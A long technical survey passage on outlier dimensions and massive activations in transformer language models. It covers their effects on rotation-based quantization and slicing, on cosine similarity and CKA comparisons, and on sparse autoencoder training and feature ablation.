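Large models lose little performance when directions are deleted, and OPT models lose less than Llama 2 models because their weak directions are weaker. Performance also depends on the sample texts. The sliced Llama 2 70B scored 73.6 percent with Alpaca but 69.8 percent with Wikipedia, perhaps because Alpaca resembles the tests.

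For smaller models, slicing gives a poor trade-off between size and perplexity. Llama 2 13B with 30 percent of its directions deleted has a perplexity of 6.99, worse than the 5.47 of the intact 7-billion-parameter model. Slicing the 70-billion-parameter model by 25 percent cut the number of GPUs needed from four to three and the time per token from 125 to 110 milliseconds.

Ashkboos and colleagues first tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norm, without this rotation, and perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. This is a weak comparison, because a weight's size does not show how strong the activations in that coordinate are. Outlier dimensions often have tiny gains, so once the gains are folded in, the weights that read those dimensions could be among the smallest. A norm-based rule might then delete the coordinates the model depends on most.

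The variance along a direction is not a perfect guide to its importance either. In one test, discarding the same share of variance in every layer, instead of the same number of directions, helped the OPT models but raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 6.84 to 7.63.

### When several outliers add up

A Hadamard rotation is ideal for a single outlier, which it divides equally among all d coordinates. With N outliers of size L, every rotated coordinate receives N contributions of L/√d, each with a plus or minus sign. If all the signs agree in some coordinate, its value is NL/√d. Narita and Sato (2026), in *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals*, prove that the square of the largest value can therefore reach N²L²/d under a fixed Hadamard matrix. If we flip the sign of each coordinate at random first, then with probability at least 1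 − δ the square is at most

(2NL²/d) · (ln 2d + ln(1/δ))

which grows with N instead of N².

Suppose a stream with 4,096 coordinates has 64 outliers, each equal to +100. Every entry in one row of the standard normalized Hadamard matrix is +1/64, so one rotated coordinate is 64 · 100/64 = 100, and the rotation has not reduced the largest value. With random signs, the largest value would typically be below 50.

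For a handful of outliers, however, random signs don't improve the guarantee. With d = 4,096 and δ = 0.05, the second limit is lower than the first only if N is above 24. Llama 2 7B has ten outlier dimensions by Dettmers and colleagues' definition. Under any Hadamard rotation, ten outliers of magnitude 100 can add up to at most 16 in a coordinate, so the worst case is mild even without random signs.

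Narita and Sato also recommend drawing several sign patterns and keeping the one that works best on sample texts. In the formula, this shrinks only the ln(1/δ) term, which lowers the limit by at most a quarter in this example. Their complete method matched SpinQuant's performance on eight Llama and Mistral models without gradient-based training. It also rounded the weights differently and rescaled the coordinates, so we can't credit the result to the choice of signs alone.

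Their analysis also splits a layer's error into a part that better-chosen weights could cancel and a part that only a different rotation or rescaling can reduce. This fits a result in SpinQuant, where Liu and colleagues got higher accuracy on Llama 2 7B (64.1 percent compared with 61.0) when they trained the rotation with only the activations quantized and left the weight errors to GPTQ.

### Rotating in blocks

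Rotating small blocks of coordinates separately reduces the computation needed for live rotations. With blocks of b coordinates, a Hadamard transform takes d log₂ b operations instead of d log₂ d. For d = 8,192 and b = 32, that is 5 rounds of additions instead of 13. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (Sanjeet, Colbert and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement on Llama 2 7B in which blocks of 32 made the live rotations 1.5 times more efficient but reduced overall latency by only 2 percent.

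Smaller blocks spread outliers less. Each rotated value is the sum of the b values in its block, with plus or minus signs, divided by √b. Its magnitude therefore can't exceed the sum of their magnitudes divided by √b, and the block with the largest sum sets the limit for the whole vector. If two outliers of 100 share a block of 16, a rotated value can reach 200/4 = 50. If they are in separate blocks, each produces values of about 25. Rotating all 4,096 coordinates together would lower the limit to 200/64, or about 3.1.

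Sanjeet and colleagues therefore reorder the coordinates before rotating, so that every block has about the same total magnitude. The reordering adds no computation at run time. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately gives the same results in any order, so the neighboring weight matrices can absorb the permutation. In a 4-bit Llama 3 1B with blocks of 16, they report recovering up to 90 percent of the full rotation's perplexity with reordering and 46 percent without it. With blocks of 128 or more, reordering closed the gap to the full rotation.

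Some models, such as Qwen3-4B, get block rotations because standard code cannot build a full-width one. QuaRot's code can only build Hadamard matrices whose size is a power of two times one of a few stored sizes. Qwen3-4B has a width of 19 × 512, and no Hadamard matrix of size 19 exists because any size above 2 must be a multiple of 4. A matrix of size 76 would work, since 76 × 128 gives the same width, but QuaRot's list lacked it. Sathyanarayanan and Xu surveyed popular models and found that a full-width Hadamard matrix exists for every width the standard code could not handle.

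How much a full-width rotation helps depends on how large the outliers still are after the block rotation. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the drop on TriviaQA from 3.8 to 1.8 points. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it changed little, because the block rotation had already lowered the crest factor to 4.1, close to the full rotation's 3.8. In Qwen3-4B, the full-width rotation was still useful when the other rotations were learned, as they are in SpinQuant.

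### Losses that the usual tests can hide

SpinQuant and SliceGPT report perplexity and accuracy on short tests of reasoning and common sense. Neither tests recall of rare facts, where Sathyanarayanan and Xu found the largest losses in rotated 4-bit models. SpinQuant's 2.9-point gap on Llama 2 7B may therefore understate what the model lost.

In the 2026 tests, for every factual question the quantized models newly got right, they newly got 3 to 17 wrong, so rounding reduced accuracy rather than just changing which questions they got right. Scores fell by at most 6 percent on a reading test whose short passages contain the answers, much less than on questions the models had to answer from memory.

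Perplexity still ranked settings well. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings on the same model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more factual accuracy. Choosing a rotation by minimizing prediction loss, as SpinQuant does, is therefore reasonable, but the remaining prediction loss is a poor estimate of the drop in factual accuracy.

The ranking can also fail when the errors are of different kinds. An unrotated 6-bit Qwen3-1.7B had nearly the same perplexity as a rotated 4-bit version but lost 11 more points on TriviaQA. Without rotation, most small values round to zero, which deletes part of the signal instead of adding noise to it.

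### What every rotation preserves

A rotation can even out the coordinates within a token's vector while leaving the vector's length unchanged. After a Hadamard rotation, the two massive activations on Llama 2 7B's first token (2,557 and −1,507) give each of the token's 4,096 coordinates a magnitude of about 16 or 64, while the coordinates of ordinary tokens stay around 0.2. If all the tokens shared one 4-bit scale, the quantization step would be about 9, and every ordinary token would round to zero.

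Giving each token its own scale solves this, as does the normalization before each block. But there is no normalization between the feed-forward neurons and their output matrix, so a token with extreme neuron values, such as those that trigger a super weight, still needs its own scale there.

Scholten, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Denoising* that rotating a weight matrix leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged. They multiply the weights by a more general matrix, which shrinks them and makes each layer less sensitive to errors from earlier layers. This slightly changes the function the model computes, even before rounding, but it improved quantized models that already used random or learned rotations.

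Rotation also keeps the relative strengths of the directions the same, because it does not change the eigenvalues of XᵀX. This limits how much rotation can help GPTQ, which rounds a weight matrix column by column. Li (2026), in *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?*, compared randomly rotated GPTQ with a method that gives every column its own step size. For the ranges of eigenvalues found in real layers, the rotated version could need 2 to 5 extra bits per weight in the worst case. But in 96 actual layers from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, it needed a median of 0.04 extra bits and at most 0.36.

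Real layers benefit from random rotation because they have a few very large eigenvalues and many of similar size. If a small fraction η of the eigenvalues have size μ, random rotation reduces the penalty they cause from about ημ to about η²μ/2. Li's analysis assumes fairly precise weights stored in a variable-length code, so these figures do not apply directly to ordinary 4-bit formats.

### What rotation methods imply about the axes

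A model can compute the same function without its outliers lying on coordinate axes. This follows from the proof of rotation invariance, and QuaRot and SpinQuant use it in models with up to 70 billion parameters. However, the same direction still carries the large value after rotation, and deleting that direction from the rotated model would do exactly as much damage as zeroing the original coordinate.

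SliceGPT works because the residual stream is much stronger in some directions than in others. If it were equally strong in every direction, deleting any quarter of the directions would remove a quarter of its squared length, and SliceGPT's choice of axes would make no difference. Rotation invariance lets us choose the axes we use to describe the stream, but it doesn't imply that the stream is equally strong in every direction.

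These methods start from finished models, so they don't show whether a model needs its usual axes during training. Elhage and colleagues' 2023 models with built-in rotations suggested that it does not. Oskin's *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) added evidence from 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, each with one fixed rotation in the middle of the stream. An extra loss term pushed the vectors in the first six layers to be perpendicular to the predicted token's direction, and those in the last six to point along it.

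Oskin reports 25 successful runs with 13 different rotations. Eight rotations were dense random matrices, and the other five only swapped pairs of coordinates and flipped signs. In these runs, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage averaged 26.3 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for ordinary models. Accuracy varied more across the runs with rotations, from 22.6 to 28.7 percent, compared with 25.4 to 27.1 percent for the ordinary models that trained successfully.

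The symmetry argument already implies that a good solution should exist for nearly any such rotation, since later layers can adjust their weights to undo it. The symmetry isn't exact in Oskin's models, because LayerNorm has a separate gain for each coordinate and the embedding and unembedding share a matrix. The runs show that AdamW can find good solutions even though it favors the coordinate axes.

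| Training | Usable models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 |
| Extra loss term, no rotation | 2 of 8 |
| Extra loss term, dense rotation | 7 of 8 |
| Extra loss term, swaps and sign flips | 9 of 9 |

Oskin concludes that supplying a rotation makes training more reliable. Comparing the last three rows supports this for models with the extra loss term. It is less clear that these models are more reliable than ordinary ones, because the groups are small and the ordinary recipe failed four times in nine, which is unusually often.

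In another experiment, Oskin drew a random set of axes before training and penalized correlations between the stream's coordinates along them in the first six layers. Seven of eight models trained successfully and adopted the chosen axes, while perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5. These runs show that the axes can change with little loss in prediction quality, but all of the models belong to one small family trained on one dataset. Oskin also did not measure outlier dimensions, so the runs do not show how changing the axes affects them.

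## How outlier dimensions distort similarity measures

Outlier dimensions also distort comparisons between a model's vectors, and rotation does not help. The standard comparison is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Two unrelated vectors of 1,000 standard Gaussian coordinates have a cosine similarity near 0, typically within 0.03. If one coordinate is 100 in both vectors, the dot product rises to about 10,000 and each squared length to about 10,999. The similarity is then 10,000/10,999, or about 0.91, even though the other 999 coordinates are still unrelated. If those coordinates were identical, the similarity would be 1, so only the range from 0.91 to 1 is left to distinguish unrelated coordinates from identical ones. Rotating both vectors together preserves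 their dot product and lengths, so a change of basis leaves the similarity at 0.91.

### Splitting cosine similarity by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so cosine similarity is one too:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| · |v|)

In the example above, the term for the outlier is 0.91 and the other 999 terms add up to about 0. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They then deleted the coordinates with the largest averages, recomputed every similarity, and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explained. The table shows results for the layer with the highest average similarity in each model.

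| Model | Layer | Average similarity | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variation explained without top coordinate | Without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12.4% | 15.0% |

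One to three coordinates supply nearly all of the average similarity. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate supplied more than 11 percent, and similarities computed after deleting three coordinates still explained at least 95 percent of the variation in the original similarities.

The last two columns matter because an outlier can distort the average without distorting comparisons, or the reverse. If it is 100 on every token, it pushes all similarities up by about the same amount, and the other coordinates still determine which pairs are most alike. If it is 100 on half the tokens and −100 on the rest, the average similarity is near 0, but every pair scores about 0.91 or −0.91 depending on two signs. In late layers, Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates drove the variation as well as the average. Euclidean distance had the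 same weakness. In layer 9 of GPT-2, distances without the three highest-variance coordinates explained 0.2 percent of the variation in the full distances. (The paper also prints results for deleting five coordinates, but they equal those for three in every transformer layer, so one of the columns is probably wrong.)

### Large coordinates and important ones

A measure that depends on three coordinates would be acceptable if the model depended on the same three. To test whether it does, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. The mismatch probably arises because cosine similarity depends on a coordinate's raw size, while the coordinate's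 effect on the output also depends on the weights that multiply it, which can be tiny.

This result is consistent with the severe damage that *BERT Busters* reported, because *BERT Busters* removed outliers from every layer at once. The result does not hold for all models, since Macocco and colleagues found that last-layer outliers help several newer models predict common words.

The dominant coordinates often had distinctive values on periods and on the first token. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions. Some of these coordinates therefore probably carry massive activations.

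### The narrow cone

These findings undercut the well-known claim in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) that the vectors of all words occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading in every direction. Ethayarajh based this claim on the average cosine similarity of random words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

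When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted five coordinates, the average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of their four models. The cone exists but comes from a few coordinates. In the toy example, an outlier of 100 puts every vector about 17.5 degrees from one axis, while the parts of the vectors in the other 999 coordinates still point in all directions.

Ethayarajh also studied how much a word's vector depends on context by comparing the same word's vectors in different sentences, subtracting the average similarity between random words to correct for the cone. The adjusted similarity fell in higher layers, and in GPT-2's last layer the vectors seemed almost completely specific to their context.

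Subtracting the baseline doesn't undo the compression. Suppose two occurrences of a word have a similarity of 0.5 on the ordinary coordinates. With the outlier included, their similarity is 0.955 and the baseline is 0.909. The adjusted value is then about 0.045, so the occurrences look barely more alike than random words, even though the word's vector is fairly stable. Timkey and van Schijndel found that with the five coordinates removed, occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in every layer. They did not test ELMo, so its cone may have another cause.

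### Whether anisotropy is harmful

Ethayarajh's paper and others like it encouraged attempts to make vectors more isotropic, meaning equally variable in all directions. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that average cosine similarity does not measure isotropy, because it is 0 for vectors with mean zero, whatever shape they form, and approaches 1 when the mean is far from zero. The paper proposes a score that does not depend on the mean or change under rotation. It is 1 when the variance is the same in all directions and near 0 when one direction holds all of it.

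In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned three small models (BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT) with an existing penalty on average cosine similarity. The penalty shifted the mean of the vectors, mainly in one coordinate, but the isotropy scores on a sentiment task were still between 0.004 and 0.007.

They then used a version of the isotropy score as the penalty, which let them raise or lower isotropy. Raising it hurt performance on nearly all of nine tasks. Lowering it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task, but never by more than about 1.2 points, and the method had extra settings to tune. The evidence that raising isotropy hurts is therefore stronger than the evidence that lowering it helps. One explanation they cite is that a classifier needs vectors to form clusters, which is incompatible with isotropy. They also caution that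 fine-tuning gives a model little time to reorganize its vectors, so a model trained from the start to be isotropic might do better.

The two positions are compatible because Timkey and van Schijndel advise correcting for outliers when measuring similarity, while Rudman and Eickhoff advise against removing anisotropy from the model. Outliers also don't account for all anisotropy. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, the five highest-variance coordinates held about 19 percent of the variance on average, with a range of 4 to 31 percent across models.

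The most extreme cases seem to involve very large values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance, while in other models it took hundreds. The paper puts Llama-3-8B in the second group, with values of at most 30 to 40, although Li found massive activations in that model. The paper's samples may have contained few first tokens, in which case the result depended on which tokens were sampled.

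### Comparing models and layers

Cosine similarity cannot compare vectors from two different models, because their coordinates have no shared meaning and may differ in number. The usual tool is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. We run both models on the same inputs and store the activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's mean,

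CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their dot product in one model times their dot product in the other. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products, and it is high when the same pairs of inputs are alike in both models.

To see which directions matter most, let λᵢ be the variance along principal component i of X, up to a constant factor, and let uᵢ list each input's position along it, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and wⱼ be the same for Y. Then

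CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·wⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢλᵢ²) · √(Σⱼμⱼ²) )

Each match between two directions counts in proportion to the product of their variances. Suppose two models each have 999 ordinary coordinates with variance 1 and an outlier with variance 100. The outlier holds 9 percent of the total variance, about the average that *Latent Performance Profiling* found for the largest coordinate. With enough inputs, chance correlations disappear and we can compute two extreme cases:

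- If the outliers match exactly and all the ordinary coordinates are unrelated, CKA is 100² / (100² + 999), or 0.91.
- If the ordinary coordinates match exactly and the outliers are unrelated, CKA is 999 / (100² + 999), or 0.09.

In real models the remaining variance is less evenly spread, which reduces the outlier's weight.

Massive activations can also make two models look more similar than they are. If one token in 128 is a first token with values as extreme as those in LLaMA2-7B, the direction that separates first tokens from the rest accounts for over 99 percent of the variance. The corresponding u mostly records which tokens came first, and that pattern is the same for any model with massive activations on first tokens. Two such models could therefore score near 1 even if they had nothing else in common.

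Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. Long runs of layers in large networks appeared nearly identical under CKA. A small group of images, often with the same background color, caused this by producing very long vectors. Leaving out the top 10 percent of these images removed the pattern in all three training runs they examined, and in one run the top 1 percent was enough.

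### Tests of the sensitivity

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far a single input can lower the score. Take n centered vectors, copy them, and move one vector x in the copy farther and farther away. The CKA between the original and the copy approaches

( |x|² / average squared length ) · √r / (n − 1)

where r is the effective number of directions defined earlier. For 10,000 vectors with r = 100 and an x of typical length, the limit is 0.001, even though 9,999 vectors are unchanged.

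Davari and colleagues confirmed in an image classifier that moving a single vector lowers CKA, although the vector had to move a long way. Moving the representations of all images in one class also sent CKA toward 0, while one linear classifier could still separate the classes in both the original and shifted sets with over 90 percent accuracy. They also trained networks whose layer-by-layer CKA maps formed pictures of a sword or a Christmas tree, with accuracy within a point of the original 85.9 percent. Language models with massive activations produce something close to these shifts on every text, although Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter such shifts.

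CKA can also miss the loss of useful information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found that CKA scores changed little when they removed low-variance components from the vectors, even when a linear classifier then performed much worse on them.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper bound on the CKA between two identical representations after strong, irrelevant noise is added to one of them. The bound is on the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of directions the original representation occupies and P is the number of inputs. For k = 10 and P = 1,000, it is about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks can carry the same information and still have a low similarity score, because rescaling or duplicating a feature changes its weight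 in the score.

Papers from 2026 handle outlier dimensions differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models using activations that it centers but does not otherwise correct. It uses only the last token of each input, which should avoid most massive activations but not outlier dimensions. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), which uses CKA to train quantized models, compares the outputs of whole layers rather than the vectors that enter normalization layers, partly because of outliers. If the layer outputs include the running sum, as they usually do, they contain the same outliers. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deletes the five highest-variance coordinates before computing CKA on GPT-2.

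### Comparing the remedies

Timkey and van Schijndel tested four corrections against human ratings of how similar or related two words are, using 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and correlated the models' similarities with the ratings.

- Centering subtracts the mean vector. It helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers also have very high variance.
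- Standardization subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It was the most successful correction, with consistent gains everywhere except in BERT's early layers.
- Removing the mean and the top seven principal components usually worked, but the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched the ratings poorly. In RoBERTa, removing only one component worked better.
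- Rank correlation replaces each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector. It improved every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization.

After correction, late layers matched human ratings about as well as middle layers did. The outliers had hidden the information about word meaning in late layers, which led earlier studies to conclude that it was lost there. The test covers only averaged word vectors, so it does not show that standardization is best for whole sentences or for CKA.

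The next table applies the corrections to the toy example. It gives the similarity of two unrelated tokens whose outliers have the same sign.

| Correction | Outlier near 100 on every token | Outlier is 100 or −100 at random | The second case after a Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Centering | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Standardizing each coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
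| Centering and deleting the highest-variance coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Centering and removing PC1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | about 0.75 |

Rotation alone corrects neither cosine similarity nor linear CKA. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves that linear CKA, like cosine similarity, is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling, but can change when directions are scaled unequally. Standardization works because it scales the coordinates unequally and the outliers lie on axes. After the Hadamard rotation, every coordinate has the same variance, so standardization divides them all by the same number and the similarity remains 0.91. Removing PC1 works in any basis because the component rotates with the data.

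A correction that equalized all directions would be too strong. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by both rotation and separate rescaling of coordinates is unaffected by every invertible linear change. Such a measure gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many coordinates as inputs. They wanted large directions to count for more. In their tests on ten image networks, linear CKA matched corresponding layers 99.3 percent of the time, compared with at most 15.1 percent for measures based on canonical correlation, which do not depend on the size of directions. Standardizing in the model's own axes is a compromise that reduces the outliers to ordinary size but keeps the extra weight of directions that combine many correlated coordinates.

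A massive activation can make standardization effectively delete its coordinate for all other tokens. If one token in 128 has a value of 2,557 in some coordinate, that coordinate's standard deviation is about 225, and dividing by it shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to about 0.001. It is therefore safer to exclude first tokens before computing the means and standard deviations.

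## How massive activations distort sparse autoencoders

Massive activations also distort the results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rebuild a language model's activations from a small number of directions, called features. Language models seem to represent more properties of text than they have coordinates, so properties have to share coordinates. Researchers hope that each SAE feature will isolate one property. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that massive activations undermine both of the usual tests of an SAE. An SAE can score almost perfectly while missing a third of the variance outside PC1, and the features that look most important can be accidents of the random starting weights.

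### Training and testing a TopK autoencoder

A TopK SAE processes an activation vector x in three steps, where μ is the average activation in the training data.

1. Subtract μ, multiply by an encoder matrix and add a bias. This gives one number per feature.
2. Set negative numbers to zero, keep the k largest of the rest, and set all others to zero. The results are the feature strengths zⱼ.
3. Rebuild the activation as x̂ = μ + b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, where b is a learned bias and dⱼ is the direction of feature j, a vector of length 1.

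Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the biases to minimize |x − x̂|². The limit k applies only to the number of active features, so their strengths can be as large as necessary.

Delisle and Tan trained such SAEs on the middle layers of ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Each SAE had k = 64 and four features per coordinate of the stream. They trained each SAE for 20,000 Adam steps on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and usually repeated the training with five random seeds.

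The standard measure of an SAE's accuracy is the share of variance it explains or, equivalently, the share it misses. To test a feature's importance, researchers typically use ablation. They replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set the feature to zero, and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises. In GPT-2, removing a single feature can raise perplexity by 17 percent.

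### The error that variance explained hides

In the ten models, PC1 held between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance, because the few tokens with massive activations lie far from all the others in nearly the same direction. Let w be this share. The reconstruction error x − x̂ has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up. If we measure each error as a fraction of the variance it applies to,

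total error = w · (error along PC1) + (1 − w) · (error outside PC1)

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 so well that the first term was less than 0.3 percent of the total error. Dropping it gives

error outside PC1 ≈ total error / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so the fraction of variance the SAE misses is about 890 times as large outside PC1 as it is overall. The SAE misses 0.037 percent of all variance but about 33 percent of the variance outside PC1. The table gives both errors for the nine models in which Delisle and Tan measured them on new text.

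| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total error | Error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
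| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The SAEs still capture a lot of structure outside PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE misses 32 percent of the variance outside PC1, while the next 64 principal components miss 59 percent on the same data.

In SAEs released by other groups, the size of the problem depends on preprocessing. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs rescale every token's vector to the same length. The error outside PC1 is 1.03 times the total error on the rescaled vectors, but 10.9 times the total on the original activations. For Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, the median ratio is 99. At the early and middle layers tested, it falls to about 1.03 if we leave out the 0.8 percent of tokens with the longest vectors, as Qwen Scope's developers did in training.

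### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Suppose a token's component along PC1 is 100v, where v has length 1. A single feature that points along v can rebuild it with a strength of 100. Two features that mostly point elsewhere can do it too:

d₁ = 0.2v + 0.98u and d₂ = 0.2v − 0.98u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. If both features have a strength of 250, their sum is 100v, because the parts along u (245 and −245) cancel. Both solutions have zero error, so the training objective does not favor either. A stream with thousands of dimensions has infinitely many possible directions u, and different starting weights lead to different choices of u. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many exact solutions exist, and that two of them can have no similar directions.

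They call these partially aligned features tiles. In the example, removing one tile leaves 50v − 245u instead of 100v, which gives a squared error of about 62,500. Removing both leaves zero, which gives a squared error of only 10,000. Ablating one feature at a time therefore makes each tile look more important than the whole signal it helps to rebuild.

The trained SAEs behave this way. Delisle and Tan took the 50 most important features in each model and removed only the part of each perpendicular to PC1. This caused 88 to 100 percent of the usual damage in four of the models most affected. The PC1 part mattered more when many aligned features were removed together. In Qwen-2.5-7B, deleting the PC1 part of 141 such features raised the loss by 6.1, while deleting their perpendicular parts raised it by only 0.7. The model does depend on PC1, but the damage from ablating a single tile comes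 mostly from breaking the cancellation.

Delisle and Tan counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1 percent of its active features, and at most 2.6 percent of the tiles recurred. Features almost unrelated to PC1 recurred at the ordinary rate. The few features that pointed mainly along PC1 recurred in every run, but five of the ten SAEs had none.

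In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. This pattern is limited to the top of the ranking. Across all features, importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19.

Setting features to zero causes some of the effect, and it also complicates ablations of outlier dimensions. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active feature's strength with another of that feature's positive values, 83 percent of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. The rate was only 28 percent in Pythia-1.4B and 52 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, so zeroing does not explain the whole effect.

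### Why Gemma and Llama differ

In the two Gemma models, 87 and 92 percent of the top 50 features recurred, well above the rate for all features. PC1 holds less of the variance in these models, and ordinary features fill most of the ranking. A comparison of layers in Pythia-1.4B supports this explanation. At the final layer, where PC1 holds only 11 percent of the variance, 96 percent of the top 50 recurred.

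The Llama models are in between, at just under 40 percent, although PC1 is as dominant in Llama-3.1-8B as in GPT-2. Delisle and Tan attribute this to the position of Llama's massive activations, which are concentrated on the special token that starts each text. Llama's tiles are therefore active almost nowhere else and account for less of the total damage.

Position cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-2 has one of the lowest recurrence rates even though its massive activations are just as concentrated on the first token. One difference is that GPT-2's texts began with ordinary words, while Llama's always began with the same special token. That token's vector is identical in every text, which may make it easier to reconstruct.

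### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how often features recurred, in percent, under two of the remedies. The first removes PC1 before training. The second keeps the original SAE but excludes features from the ranking whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more.

| Model | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1 removed | Top 50, aligned features left out | All features, PC1 removed |
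|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 44.3 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 45.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 46.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 58.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56 | 38 | 84 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 61.4 |
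| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 62.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 60.6 |

Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output, so the language model still receives its massive activations. This matters because replacing the PC1 component with its average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

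This remedy also improves reconstruction. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models. Inserting the reconstruction into Qwen-2.5-7B raised its loss by 0.065, compared with 0.115 for the standard SAE. The SAE no longer has to use features to reconstruct PC1. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs of three models used about 63 of their 64 active features for this.

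In Qwen-2.5-7B, even ordinary tokens used about 27 features that were partly aligned with PC1. Subtracting the mean is a likely reason. If 2 percent of tokens have a value of 10,000 in some coordinate and the rest have 0, the mean is 200, and subtracting it leaves every ordinary token at −200. The SAE then has to reconstruct that offset on nearly every token.

Leaving aligned features out of the ranking requires no retraining and makes the top 50 about as reproducible, but it does not change the reconstruction.

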